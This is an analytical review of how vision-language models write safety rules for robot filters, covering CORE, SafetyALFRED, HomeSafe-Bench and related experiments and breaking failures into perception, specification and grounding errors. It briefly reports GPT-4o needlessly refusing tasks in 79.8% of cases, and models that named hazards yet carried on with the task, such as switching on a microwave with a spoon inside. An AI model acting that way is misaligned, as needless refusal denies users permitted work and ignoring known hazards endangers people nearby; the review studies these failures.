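The score counts a wet-floor sign as a failure whether the model misses the sign or recognises it but treats it as an ordinary obstacle. When the team removed the prompt's safety instructions and kept the same images, the score fell from 85% to 80%. When they kept the instructions but stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, it fell to 77%. These differences are small for 100 images, but they suggest that the score measures more than perception. Another model, Llava 13B, scored zero because its answers didn't follow the required format.

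The mix of perception errors and rule errors doesn't affect the theorem, since an undetected hazard is equally dangerous whatever the cause. But an engineer trying to reduce the 15% can't tell from the score whether to improve the model's vision or its rules. The score also leaves out grounding errors, which occur after the model has answered.

The answers for the test images have the same weakness as any "true" rule, since whoever supplied them may have overlooked the hot pan. The 85% would then measure agreement with answers that omit hot pans.

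This test doesn't measure γ either, because images labelled from one list can't show how often a robot will meet hazards missing from that list, so the designer has to choose a value. If she sets γ at 3.3% but the model fails to name the hazard in 5% of contexts, the bound is 11.7% instead of 10%.

### The 90% certificate and the 93% result

From this calibration, Ravichandran and colleagues derive a certificate at δ = 0.1, which means that the robot should complete at least 90% of its journeys safely if the assumptions hold. In the main text, they assign one third of the allowed 10% risk to γ. In the appendix calculation, however, they set γ to zero and acknowledge that this is "not conservative". The certificate therefore has no margin for contexts in which the model detects hazards less often than assumed.

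The appendix also calculates that the robot gets three looks, since covering 4 m at its top speed of 0.35 m/s takes 11.4 seconds and each answer takes about three seconds. But the team's own timings average 4.1 seconds in the image test and 4.4 seconds for the full reasoning step, which leaves time for only two looks. With a detection rate of 75%, three independent looks all fail 1.6% of the time, while two both fail 6.3% of the time, which would use up most of the 10%.

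In simulation, CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 28 of the 30 runs designed to provoke it, or about 93%. The team takes this as empirical support for the certificate. The result is compatible with a true rate of 90% and gives no sign that the calculation is badly wrong for these tasks. But with only 30 runs, a standard 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 78% to 99%. On a real robot, CORE prevented the behaviour in 13 of 15 runs, which is slightly below 90% but too few runs to contradict it.

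The agreement provides almost no evidence about γ. The 30 runs were five repetitions of six situations the researchers designed: a line of cones, a forklift, a wet-floor sign, a person, a kerb and a patch of grass. The calibration images came from the same setup. If a robot passed a danger nobody had listed, the run would still count as a success. Random sampling wouldn't have helped much with so few situations. If the model never names 5% of hazards, a random sample of six hazards would include none of those 74% of the time.

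### The case for a conditional guarantee

A guarantee with conditions can still be useful, and Ravichandran and colleagues make theirs unusually easy to inspect. They separate the risk that repeated looks can reduce from the risk in contexts where the detection rate doesn't hold, and engineers can measure much of the first. Engineers can then use the theorem to calculate a maximum speed for the robot from the detection rate and the model's response time, which they couldn't do from an accuracy score of 85% alone. The slower the model responds, the lower that maximum speed is.

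The researchers also publish a more pessimistic calculation. If the 25% of misses the calibration allows for all occur in contexts where the model always fails, and the model works almost perfectly everywhere else, the certificate drops from 90% to 75%. They also acknowledge that their method uses an average error rate and doesn't estimate the uncertainty of each answer.

Hand-written rules have the same problem. A filter with a fixed knife rule can have an exact proof about knives, but that proof covers the pan no better than CORE's does. CORE's calculation at least includes a term for hazards its model fails to name, although nobody knows the term's value.

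Ravichandran and several colleagues also argue for more than one line of defence. Their proposal, described in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), combines explicit rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the system and training data about safety. One of them, Hamed Hassani, says, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end." On this view, CORE's theorem needs to cover only its own layer of defence.

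Another layer helps less if it misses the same hazards as the existing ones. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a separate safety checker is effective only if its constraints are valid and its failures are sufficiently independent of those of the system it checks. In the repeated-looks example, a second checker that recognised half of the hazards the first never names would lower the 5% floor to 2.5%. A second copy of the same model, given the same prompt, would probably leave the floor at 5%.

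## Robot experiments that trace failures to their source

Looking at a scene repeatedly can't reveal a kind of hazard that the model never names. Researchers have to run the systems and examine each failure to learn how often models leave out hazards and how often they misread the scene. Few teams have done this, and their counts are small.

### How many rules GPT-4o gets right

In a 2025 journal paper, Brunke and colleagues tested the rule-writing step without the robot. They compared GPT-4o's answers with just over 50 correct constraints they had compiled, some for objects and scenes that were not in the robot experiments. GPT-4o again worked from text alone, using a scene description that a user writes or another model produces from a few images.

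When one prompt asked for all the constraints at once, 29% of the constraints the model produced were correct (precision), and it produced 78% of the correct constraints (recall). When each prompt asked about a single item, such as one object and one spatial relation, precision rose to 60% and recall to 99%.

If exactly 50 constraints were correct, the single prompt would miss 11 of them and add about 95 that don't belong. The separate prompts would miss hardly any and add about 33. Recall matters more for safety, because a missing constraint leaves a hazard open, while an unnecessary one makes the robot take a detour. But if 40% of its constraints are unnecessary, a robot may have little room to move on a crowded counter.

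Accuracy may fall below 99% on new objects, because the team adjusted the prompt until it reached the accuracy they wanted on this same set. The 99% may also be an average over several runs, since one miss among 51 constraints gives 98% and no misses gives 100%.

Because the test supplied the objects' names, any missed constraint had to be a specification error. The test did not measure how often the cameras and segmentation model would have gotten a name wrong.

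### Zero violations of the filter's own limits

People steered a robot arm through three tabletop scenes with its gripper empty or holding a dry sponge, a cup of water, a lit candle or a knife. Each method had 40 runs, five for each of eight combinations of scene and object. The score was the share of time steps in which the arm violated any constraint.

Without a filter, the average ranged from 11% to 70% across the combinations. A filter that handled only collisions and the arm's own limits brought it to zero in three combinations and left it between 31% and 65% in the other five. With the semantic filter, it was 0% in all 40 runs.

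The semantic constraints in this count were the ones GPT-4o had written and the filter was enforcing, so the team was counting exits from P, the set the filter allows. The count of zero shows that the filter kept a physical arm within its limits while a person pushed against them, which is a real engineering result. But a rule that GPT-4o left out, such as one against holding a candle under the balloons, could not have affected the count.

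A smaller gap is that a cup of water could tip over without adding to the violations, because the formal definition of the semantic safe set covers only positions. Measuring spilled water would have covered this. The filter limits the cup's rotation through a penalty that it weighs against following the command, because a strict limit could leave it with no permitted command. The median angular speed was about 75% lower when the penalty was active.

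The team also trained control policies for five transport tasks in a real kitchen and ran each five times. The filter stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a pressurised spray can on a stove.

### Why the word "pan" carries no temperature

The stove is an easier case than the frying pan, which is hot only some of the time. The word "stove" suggests heat whether or not the stove is on, so a model can write a sensible rule from the name.

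In this system, GPT-4o would receive text such as "kitchen counter", "tea towel" and "frying pan". The text is the same whether the pan is at 20 °C or 180 °C, so the model can't, except by chance, write a rule that keeps the towel away from hot pans but not cold ones.

The scene description can tell GPT-4o that a pan is hot. If the user writes that the pan has just come off the stove, GPT-4o can write the right rule, but then the user has already spotted the hazard. If another model writes the description from images, it might mention a lit burner or rising steam, but the images may show neither if someone moved the pan to the counter a minute ago.

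Giving the model the image preserves more of the scene than giving it a text description. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues compared their image-based system with a text-only version, inspired by Brunke's, that turns the image into a description before reasoning about hazards. They simulated three tasks with preventable hazards and three harmless variants. On average, the image-based system completed the task without entering a hazardous region in 81.4% of runs, and the text-only version did so in 34.5%. A version given the task but no information about the scene did so in 45.6%.

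The text description did worse than no description, partly because of the scenes where the robot had to open a drawer. In those scenes, both weaker versions often failed to name the target object, so the robot couldn't complete the task even when nothing dangerous was nearby.

The image doesn't show how hot the pan is, and thermal cameras have limits too. In the *Safe-Night VLA* experiments, a cold bottle was hard to locate in the dark when its temperature was close to that of its surroundings.

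### CORE in simulation and on a real robot

Ravichandran and colleagues assigned each of CORE's failures to one of three stages. In a context failure, the rules were wrong for the situation. In a grounding failure, the system put the right rules in the wrong place. In an enforcement failure, the robot broke correctly placed rules.

They ran twelve simulated tasks five times each, with random starting positions, in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. In six tasks, the robot's ordinary controller tried to drive it into a hazard. In the other six, the planned route was safe, and the filter had only to stay out of the way. The reported percentages correspond to these counts:

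| System | Safe tasks passed (of 30) | Unsafe tasks passed (of 30) | Total (of 60) | Context failures | Grounding failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules supplied | 30 | 29 | 59 (98.3%) | 0 | 1 |
| CORE | 29 | 28 | 57 (95.0%) | 2 | 1 |
| Rules fixed in advance | 28 | 5 | 33 (55.0%) | 26 | 1 |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 30 | 0 | 30 (50.0%) | 30 | 0 |

No system had an enforcement failure. The published figure of 100% context failures for obstacle avoidance is a share of that system's failures, whereas the other figures are shares of all trials. As a share of all trials, it would be 50%.

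For the version with fixed rules, a language model wrote the rules before the robot set off, using the same safety instructions but no images. Its rules were generic, such as avoiding anything that indicates a hazard, and worked only in obvious cases such as prominent warning signs. The gap between 5 and 28 unsafe tasks shows how much the images contributed. An engineer who knew that the robot was going to a warehouse would have listed cones and forklifts, so the gap doesn't show that a model writes better rules than an engineer. The version with the true rules is closer to that engineer's list, and it did slightly better than CORE, although a difference of two trials in 60 could easily be chance.

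The team ran six tasks five times each in a laboratory on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. CORE passed 26 of 30 trials (reported as 86.6%), including 13 of 15 on the safe tasks and 13 of 15 on the unsafe ones. The team attributes failures in 3.9% of trials to context and 9.0% to grounding, but neither figure matches a whole number of trials, since one trial is 3.3% and three are 10.0%. In one failed trial, the model's rule was too cautious and blocked a safe route. The team attributes all the other failures to misplaced constraints and misdetected objects, which implies one context failure and three grounding failures.

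Grounding errors caused three of the four failures on the real robot, but this is weak evidence that they dominate, since a standard 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 30% to 95%. A plausible physical reason is that Spot's depth readings were noisy and sparse. The team used a neural network to fill them in and then scaled its output to match the real measurements, which wasn't necessary in simulation.

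The failures also differed in how dangerous they were. In simulation, both of CORE's failures on unsafe tasks appear to have been context failures, while its grounding failure put an obstacle that wasn't there on a safe route. On Spot, the one context failure blocked a safe route, so by elimination both failures on unsafe tasks were grounding failures. An engineer who had only the simulated results would have worked on the model's rules, but the results from the real robot suggest improving depth and segmentation.

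CORE's depth limits also affect which hazards it can place on the map. It discards depth measurements closer than 3 m, because a nearby obstacle blocks much of the camera's view and makes wrong rules more likely, and those beyond 7 m, where depth estimates degrade. A wet patch that the robot first recognises at 2 m therefore gets no region on the map, even if the model writes the right rule at once.

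### The overlooked wet-floor sign

One of the two context failures in simulation shows how much the attribution of a failure depends on definitions. The task sent the robot towards a wet-floor sign in a hospital. The model wrote the right limit in four of five trials. In the fifth, the sign was visible in the image, but the model listed only the floor, a trash can and a table. Its written justification was "AROUND is not needed as there are no hazards or social entities." The filter therefore received no limit for the area around the sign.

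Ravichandran and colleagues count this as a context failure because the rules were wrong for the situation. But it could equally be a perception error, since a perfect reading of the image would include the sign, and the other four trials show that the model can write the right rule for it.

CORE's prompt supports that reading because it tells the model to put a collision buffer around every solid object, harmless or not. If the model had recognised the sign and judged it unimportant, it should still have listed it as an obstacle, like the trash can.

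The prompt also gives weaker support to the opposite reading. It instructs the model to list only what matters for immediate navigation and to leave out anything in the distance, so the model may have recognised the sign and dropped it as too far away. That would be closer to a specification error. The model's written justification isn't enough to tell which happened, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it arrived at an answer.

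Asking the same model whether the same image contains a wet-floor sign would help locate the failure. If it repeatedly answered no, the problem would be perception. If it answered yes, the problem would more likely be in the step from recognising the sign to writing a limit.

Supplying the correct rule can't distinguish wrong perception from a wrong rule here, because it fixes both. An instruction to stay away from wet-floor signs names the object, so the segmentation model searches the image for the sign and marks its region even if the vision-language model would have overlooked it.

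CORE classifies failures by software component. "Context" covers all of the vision-language model's errors, whether it misreads the image or omits a rule. "Grounding" covers errors in the later components, including the segmentation model's misdetections, some of which would count as perception errors. This scheme is sensible for deciding which component to repair, but dividing the published totals into perception errors and specification errors would require going back to the individual runs.

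### The choice of model and answer format

Ravichandran and colleagues compared five models in the 100-image test in which Gemma 3 27B scored 85% on unsafe regions. That model also did best on safe regions, with 91%. The smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 83% on safe regions and 67% on unsafe ones. Qwen3-VL 30B scored 77% on safe regions and 73% on unsafe ones, while Llava 34B, the largest model in the test, scored only 49% and 56%.

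Response times differed even more. Qwen3-VL took 26.6 seconds per answer, long enough for a robot moving at CORE's top speed of 0.35 m/s to travel more than 9 m. Gemma 3 12B took 2.2 seconds, about half as long as the 27B version. Two independent checks by the 12B model would therefore take about as long as one by the 27B model, and would miss about 11% of unsafe regions instead of 15%. But this advantage disappears if the smaller model keeps overlooking the same kinds of hazard. The team left that trade-off for later work.

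Newer models do much better on some tests, but the required answer format can undo part of the gain. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues gave seven models the same hazard scenes, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a fixed set of functions to call, such as "avoid above". The figures are the shares of hazards that each model missed:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fixed functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.0% | 7.5% |
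| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini ER 2 | 13.2% | 41.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-6 | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6.3% | 10.8% |

The functions reduced misses for three models and increased them for four. Gemini 3.1 Pro found nearly every hazard with an ordinary prompt but missed almost a quarter with the functions. The extra misses probably arose when the model turned recognised hazards into formal limits, since the images were the same and a worse view of the scene can't explain them.

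The functions also improved the combined score for precision and recall in five of the seven models and stopped GPT-4o from refusing tasks needlessly, which it had done in 79.8% of cases with the ordinary prompt. The team used GPT-4o for its robot experiments because it cost less, and notes that a stronger model could replace it without other changes to the system.

On a real robot arm, the system avoided the hazardous regions in all ten runs, five with a cup of coffee near a laptop and five with a dripping raw steak. It completed nine of the ten tasks. A filter that only avoided obstacles completed every task, but only one of its five runs in each scene was safe.

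### When the user states the rule

One remedy for models leaving out hazards is to let people name them. In *From Words to Safety*, a user gives a mobile robot an instruction such as "Don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o turns the sentence into a template with the type of limit, the object, a buffer distance and maximum speeds. Other software finds the desk. A filter then simulates possible movements a short way ahead and replaces commands that would break the rule.

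In a separate test of the translation, GPT-4o received each of twelve instructions five times. It produced the correct limits in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. No attempt ended in a wrong rule that the user didn't know about. For a safety system, this is probably the more useful result, since answering a question takes the user only a few seconds.

They then ran 22 instructions in simulation, again five times each. Converted from percentages to whole runs, the results are:

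- The robot reached its goal and obeyed the instruction in 93 of 110 runs.
- In seven runs, it ran out of time because perception had made the forbidden area too large.
- In seven more, it ran out of time because the filter kept overriding the controller although a permitted route existed.
- In three, it broke the instruction.

Most failures here were needless blocks. The simulation gave the robot noise-free sensors and perfect knowledge of its own position, so a real building would probably produce more perception errors of the dangerous kind. The team lists missed objects and drift in the robot's estimated position among the ways its system can fail. In a hardware demonstration in a cluttered office, the robot stayed out from under the standing desk, while the version without language rules tried to take the shortcut beneath it.

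With this design, the model does not have to identify the hazard itself. The design can even handle a property the robot does not sense. The person who took the pan off the stove knows that it is hot and can tell the robot to keep the towel away from it, so no camera would have to measure the temperature.

The user, rather than the model, may now leave out a hazard. Someone who warns the robot about the knife but forgets the pan creates the same gap as a model that writes only a knife rule. Users also have to keep the list current, because a warning about a hot pan is out of date half an hour later. The translation step can still introduce specification errors. For example, "Be extra careful near stairs" contains no distance or speed, so GPT-4o has to choose both.

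With some instructions, the user identifies a hazard and the model has to work out the constraint. In one test, the user said only that fruits can fall from the trees, and the model had to infer that the robot should stay clear of the trees. The robot never broke either of the two instructions of this kind, but it reached its goal in only six of ten runs.

### Newer studies that sort failures by stage

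*Body and Soul* (2026), the largest recent audit, covers robots without a safety filter. It examined 193 of the 893 failures of Xiaomi-Robotics-1, a robot control model, on a benchmark of household tasks. After weighting by task type, it estimates that 43% of failures involved a wrong decision, such as choosing the wrong object or losing track of the order of steps, and 53% were failures of physical execution, such as a poor grasp. Violations of a task constraint made up 0.3%.

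An audit of failed tasks is a poor way to find missing safety rules, so that last number doesn't show that they hardly matter. A robot that delivers the towel after trailing it across a hot pan has completed its task, so the audit leaves that run out. The audit's method is more useful: for each execution failure, the researchers checked whether the robot had completed the same task in another trial. Researchers can use the same check to tell whether the model missed the wet-floor sign in an occasional lapse or never names that kind of hazard. Four of the five trials were correct, which suggests an occasional lapse.

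A model can also know a safety rule but fail to apply it to the robot's motion. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) studied a model that writes navigation code, because researchers can read the clearances and speeds directly from the code. To find out where the safety knowledge was lost, they also showed the model the same scene and asked only for the numbers, such as a clearance of 35 cm at 60% of normal speed. They then split the task into two queries, one for the code without numbers and one for the numbers. A model might know that a robot should pass a glass vase more slowly than a cushion and still write the same speed for both. If it gives the cautious number when the question is simpler, better vision won't fix the problem.

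*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* scores each stage of a task separately. In a block-stacking task, the filter usually guided the arm to the block named in the instruction, but the arm completed the stack much less often because many attempts failed after that point. In two other tasks, the researchers ran the same filter twice per scene with the same instruction, once with the controller steering towards the forbidden object and once with it steering towards a harmless one. A filter that avoids every object would pass the first run but fail the second, so the two runs together test whether the filter applies the rule to the right object.

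Kim and colleagues found a failure that fits none of CORE's three stages. In 50 trials, their robot arm tilted an opaque bottle full of rice. The definition of a spill was correct, but the system with only a colour camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, this happened for only one movement. The predictions were wrong because the camera could not detect what was in the bottle.

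### Hazards that the experimenters chose

In nearly all of these experiments, the same team chose the hazards and decided the correct rules, and often it also wrote the prompt. CORE's prompt names no specific object, but it describes categories such as objects that mark a dangerous area, people who need space, barriers formed by a row of objects, and surfaces not meant for travel. All six unsafe tasks in simulation fit one of these categories. The prompt therefore supplied most of each rule, and the model mainly had to recognise an example. A test like this will tend to produce misread scenes and few missing rules.

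The comparisons are still useful. CORE handled 28 of 30 unsafe tasks, while obstacle avoidance failed all 30, and that result holds however the failures are categorized. A team can also use the stage counts to decide what to repair next, as with the depth problems on Spot. But the share of context failures in a designed test can't be used to estimate how often a robot in someone's kitchen would lack a rule it needed.

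Experimenters can rely less on their own rules by measuring harm directly. Kim and colleagues measured the wax's temperature, and they counted a spill when more than five grains of rice left the bottle. They still chose which harms to measure, but they would have detected overheated wax even from a cause they hadn't thought of. Counting scorched towels would likewise expose the missing pan rule, but only if someone had put a hot pan on the counter.

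## Tests that give the model a correct description of the scene

Testing whether a robot's rules cover a hot pan requires a scene with a hot pan in it, and trials on a real arm are slow. A simulator can place hazards in a thousand scenes. It also stores the state of every object, so it can produce a correct written description of each scene to give the model along with the image. If the model is given a description that includes an open cabinet and still doesn't label it a hazard, a misread image can't be the reason.

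### Six hazards in simulated kitchens

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, took 30 kitchens and five kinds of household task, such as washing or heating an object, from an older benchmark for robots that follow written instructions. They then added hazards of six kinds:

- a metal or flammable object in the microwave
- an open cabinet, which someone could trip over or fall against
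- a stove burner left on
- a phone, a book or a roll of paper towels in the sink
- an open fridge
- an object lying on a dirty floor

The lit burner comes closest to the hot pan, but the models could usually see from the image that a burner was on.

The team tested eleven models, all released in 2025. Nine are open-weight models from the Qwen 2.5 VL, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, are closed models from Google.

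Each model was tested on recognising hazards and on mitigating them. In the recognition test, it looked at a scene from the robot's viewpoint and answered whether there was a hazard and what it was. This format follows Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks, which test whether models recognise danger in written scenarios, images and videos. A smaller language model checked whether the tested model's answer amounted to a statement such as "the open cabinet is a safety hazard". In the mitigation test, the model had a task to finish and chose the robot's next action. It succeeded only if it chose the one action that removed the hazard, such as taking the spoon out of the microwave, and said its purpose was to remove a hazard.

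The models did both jobs with the image alone and again with the image and the simulator's description. The table gives the average success rate over the six hazards for the two closed models and the largest model in each open family:

| Model | Recognition, image only | Recognition, with description | Mitigation, image only | Mitigation, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 92.5% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
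| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 41.5% | 77.9% | 20.4% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 39.5% | 60.8% | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 35.1% | 57.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.8% | 41.0% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The Gemini 2.5 Pro figures are less certain than the others because the team ran that model on only 100 examples to save money. The percentages for the open models are consistent with a total of about 1,000 hazardous scenes.

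The description removed most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition failures. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B missed 60.5% of the hazards with the image alone and 39.2% with the description, so a perfect camera and object detector would not prevent the remaining misses.

Gemma 3 27B, which scored 85% on unsafe regions in CORE's image test, named only 26.8% of the hazards from images in this test. The two tests use different hazards and different prompts. Here the model gets no list of hazard categories, only the question of whether the scene contains a safety hazard and what it is. The lower score is consistent with the suspicion that CORE's prompt supplied much of each rule.

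### The open cabinet in plain text

Open cabinets were the hazard that models most often omitted despite a correct description of the scene, which includes whether each object is open or closed. Such omissions are the closest these results come to a missing pan rule. With the description, none of the nine open-weight models named the open cabinet as a hazard in more than 16% of scenes. Qwen 2.5 VL 72B improved only from 9.9% without the description to 14.1% with it. Gemma 3 27B fell from 2.8% to 1.4%, which fits a drop from six scenes to three out of about 213. The two Gemini models did much better, with 59.6% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 76.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

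The wording of the prompt also affected open-weight models' scores on open cabinets. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues tried a longer prompt, which explained the robot's actions and included a worked example of a different hazard. With the description, this prompt raised Gemma 3 27B's score from 1.4% to 17.4% and lowered Qwen 2.5 VL 72B's from 14.1% to 0.5%. If the models didn't know that people trip over cabinet doors, their scores wouldn't change this much with the wording of the question.

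The model may also have missed the word "open" in a long list of properties. Asking it whether the cabinet is open would reveal such a reading error.

The researchers labeled open cabinets as hazards, but a reasonable person might disagree about a high one that nobody will walk into. A phone in the sink is easier to agree on. When given the description, the open-weight models had recognition rates for wet phones and books ranging from 3.8% to 67.9%, so they also miss hazards that are less debatable.

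### Hints in the description

The simulator's description gives each object's temperature, mass and material, whether it is clean, and what a robot can do with it. No ordinary camera could supply some of these facts. For the frying pan, the description would supply the unsensed property as well as everything visible, so a pan rule written with its help wouldn't be evidence of a perception error.

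A description can also help by drawing attention to a fact that the model could already see. If the text says that the spoon in the microwave is metal, the model only has to infer that the spoon doesn't belong there. With a description, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recognition of objects that don't belong in a microwave rose from 28.6% to 100%, but we can't tell from the scores how much of that rise came from correcting its vision.

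The burner results are the best evidence that the description does more than correct misreadings. From images alone, Qwen3-VL 8B recognised the lit burner as a hazard in 91.2% of scenes but turned it off in only 7.0%. With the description, it turned the burner off in 70.2%. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues suggest that a model can use a short text more easily than all the information in an image while it is planning.

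A correct description may also hint at the answer, so the improvement it brings can't all be attributed to corrected perception. The remaining omissions are easier to interpret, since a hint could only have made them rarer.

High recognition scores also came with many false alarms. In steps where the researchers had added no hazard, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported one 94.2% of the time from images and 87.1% with the description. For Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the rates were 73.4% and 64.4%. Some of these reports may be right, because an ordinary kitchen already contains hazards such as knives and appliances. Others are plainly wrong, such as one model's warning that the robot might drop a kettle onto a hot stove when the stove was off and some distance away.

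### Naming a hazard and removing it

Given a correct description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the open cabinet as a danger in 76.5% of cases but closed it in only 11.8%, consistent with 13 and 2 of 17 scenes. For wet phones and books, it named the danger in 85.7% of cases and removed it in 35.7%. Neither wrong perception nor failure to recognize the danger explains these gaps between naming a danger and acting on it.

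Most of the wrong actions were ordinary next steps of the task. In 55% of the failures involving a microwave, the model closed the microwave door or switched the microwave on. In 39% of those involving a sink, it turned on the tap. The models could usually plan well enough when there was no hazard. With the description, Qwen3-VL 32B chose the expected action in 80.7% of hazard-free steps that involved handling something, but it removed only 19.7% of hazards. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the models prioritized finishing the task over removing the hazard.

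Open fridges showed the opposite pattern, with mitigation more common than recognition. From images alone, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 named the open fridge as a hazard in 5.6% of scenes but closed it in 93.5%. The mitigation prompt probably explains part of this gap, because it tells the model to deal with hazards first and shows an example. When the team added similar material to the recognition prompt, Qwen3-VL 32B's recognition of open fridges from images rose from 9.5% to 70.6%. A model that doesn't mention a hazard may not have classed it as something the question covered.

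The team then split the work between two copies of the same model. One looked for hazards, and the other received its report and chose the action. Qwen3-VL 32B's success with microwaves rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, and its average rose from 19.7% to 32.5%. But the share of scenes in which it turned off the burner fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

A safety filter applies its limits regardless of the task planner's output, so for the systems that Brunke, Ravichandran and their colleagues built, a model's scores for recognizing hazards are more relevant than its scores for mitigating them. The filter can do only part of the mitigation, though, because it can keep a towel away from a lit burner but can't turn the burner off. The model also has to turn "the burner is on" into a limit that the filter can use, and Sosa Guzmán and colleagues found that some models lose hazards at that step.

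Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also sorted 162 failures by hand:

| Failure | Number |
|---|---|
| Named the hazard, then ignored it when acting | 55 |
| Never detected the hazard | 43 |
| Reported an unrelated or imaginary hazard | 42 |
| Saw the object but not the danger | 11 |
| Lost track of the task | 7 |
| Answered in the wrong format | 4 |

The 11 cases in the fourth row are the clearest specification errors. In one, the model identified a spoon in the microwave, classified the scene as safe and switched the microwave on. The 43 cases above them count as perception errors because the model's description of the scene didn't mention the dangerous object. As with CORE's wet-floor sign, this omission doesn't prove that the model failed to detect the object.

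### Small accidents and fatal ones

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 438 short videos in which a household robot does something dangerous. Video can show motion that a still image can't, such as a robot's arm swinging towards a vase. A video-generation model made some of the videos, and the team recorded others in a physics simulator. The ideas for the accidents came from a language model and from hospital injury records. The videos cover six parts of a home, including the bathroom and balcony but not the kitchen. The sixteen models in the main comparison date from 2024 to early 2026 and include GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025.

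Two annotators first rated how hard each danger is to recognise. Flames and collisions are easy to see. Recognising hot surfaces and unstable objects requires some knowledge of physical properties. The hardest dangers to recognise are hidden or still to come, such as a sealed container in a microwave.

These ratings partly determine how Pu and colleagues label a missed danger. They use "visual entity omission" when the danger is obvious or physical and the model calls the scene safe without mentioning the key object. They use "physical reasoning deficit" when the danger is in the hardest group and the model identifies the objects but foresees no harm. The remaining labels cover warnings that come too early or too late and answers in the wrong format.

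The mix of errors changed with the severity of the accident. In the most minor accidents, such as a superficial graze, visual omissions made up 65.5% of outcomes for Qwen3-VL 30B and 48.0% for GPT-5.1. In life-threatening ones, reasoning deficits rose to 17.2% for a Qwen3 model. The researchers explain that small accidents leave few visible signs, while in fatal ones the objects are easy to see but the consequences take some thought to work out.

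That is plausible, but the labels could produce the same pattern on their own. Most minor accidents may be bumps and spills that annotators rate as obvious, while more of the fatal ones may involve hidden dangers. Missed minor accidents would then tend to get the visual label and missed fatal ones the reasoning label, even if the models failed in the same way on both. Comparing severity levels within a single difficulty group would show whether the labels explain the pattern.

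In one case that doesn't depend on the labels, a robot put a sealed plastic container into a microwave. GPT-5.1 identified both objects and read the scene correctly, but it had no rule for it. It praised how gently the robot placed the container and kept calling the scene safe.

The researchers' own monitor, which pairs a fast model with a slower one, did recognise the danger, and they credit the slower model's reasoning. However, its prompt includes the rule that a sealed container plus a microwave means danger of explosion, which nearly supplies the true rule. The result shows that a model can apply a rule it has been given, but it is weaker evidence that the model would have thought of the rule itself.

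All 438 videos contain a danger, so the test can measure warnings that come before the danger begins but not alarms in safe scenes. Claude Opus 4.1 warned early in 66.9% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 37.9%. Some of these early warnings are debatable, because in their first round the two annotators placed the start of the danger 1.1 seconds apart on average. The team had 238 videos annotated again after disagreements of various kinds.

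### Failures that better sight or better reasoning would fix

*Perception or Reasoning?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), which measures how many of a model's failures disappear with better visual information and how many disappear with a better reasoner. It does not label individual failures, because labels assigned after a failure depend heavily on what the model happened to write.

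The procedure, for one model and one benchmark, is as follows:

1. Run the model on the questions and keep those it answers incorrectly.
2. Have a stronger model describe each image in detail without seeing the question. Let the original model try again, once with the description alone and once with the description and the image. If either attempt succeeds, the failure counts as recoverable through perception.
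3. Have the original model describe the image, also without seeing the question, and let the stronger model answer from that description. If it succeeds, the failure counts as recoverable through reasoning, provided that the stronger model can also answer from the image itself.
4. Repeat with a second strong model, and count a failure as recoverable if either of them made the difference.
5. Divide each count by the total number of failures.

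The two resulting fractions are the model's perceptual headroom and its reasoning headroom. A failure can count towards both or neither.

The third step assumes that a model's description preserves what the model perceived in the image. To check this, Yang and colleagues had each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Mean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the model, so the descriptions lost little information.

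They applied the method to four models from 2025 on 17 general visual benchmarks, with 200 examples from each. The stronger models were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, both from 2026. Averaged over the benchmarks, the results were:

| Model | Recoverable through perception | Recoverable through reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 46% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 43% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 45% | 33% |
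| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 36% |

Of the failures that at least one kind of help could fix, roughly 40% could be fixed by either kind alone. These failures resemble the arm that stopped too close to the knife. If a study gives each of them a single label, the choice of label is arbitrary.

Whether stronger perception or stronger reasoning recovers more failures depends on the model as well as the test. On MME, a broad test of vision and simple reasoning, stronger reasoning recovered 70% of Qwen3-VL 2B's failures and stronger perception recovered 55%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 51% and 79%. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems about charts and diagrams, stronger perception recovered more failures than stronger reasoning for all four models. Knowing that a test is meant to measure reasoning is therefore little help in explaining why a particular model fails it.

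The procedure may partly explain perception's lead in the averages. Each failure has four chances to count as recoverable through perception, from two strong models with and without the image, but only two chances to count as recoverable through reasoning. Nine of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so extra attempts produce more correct answers by luck.

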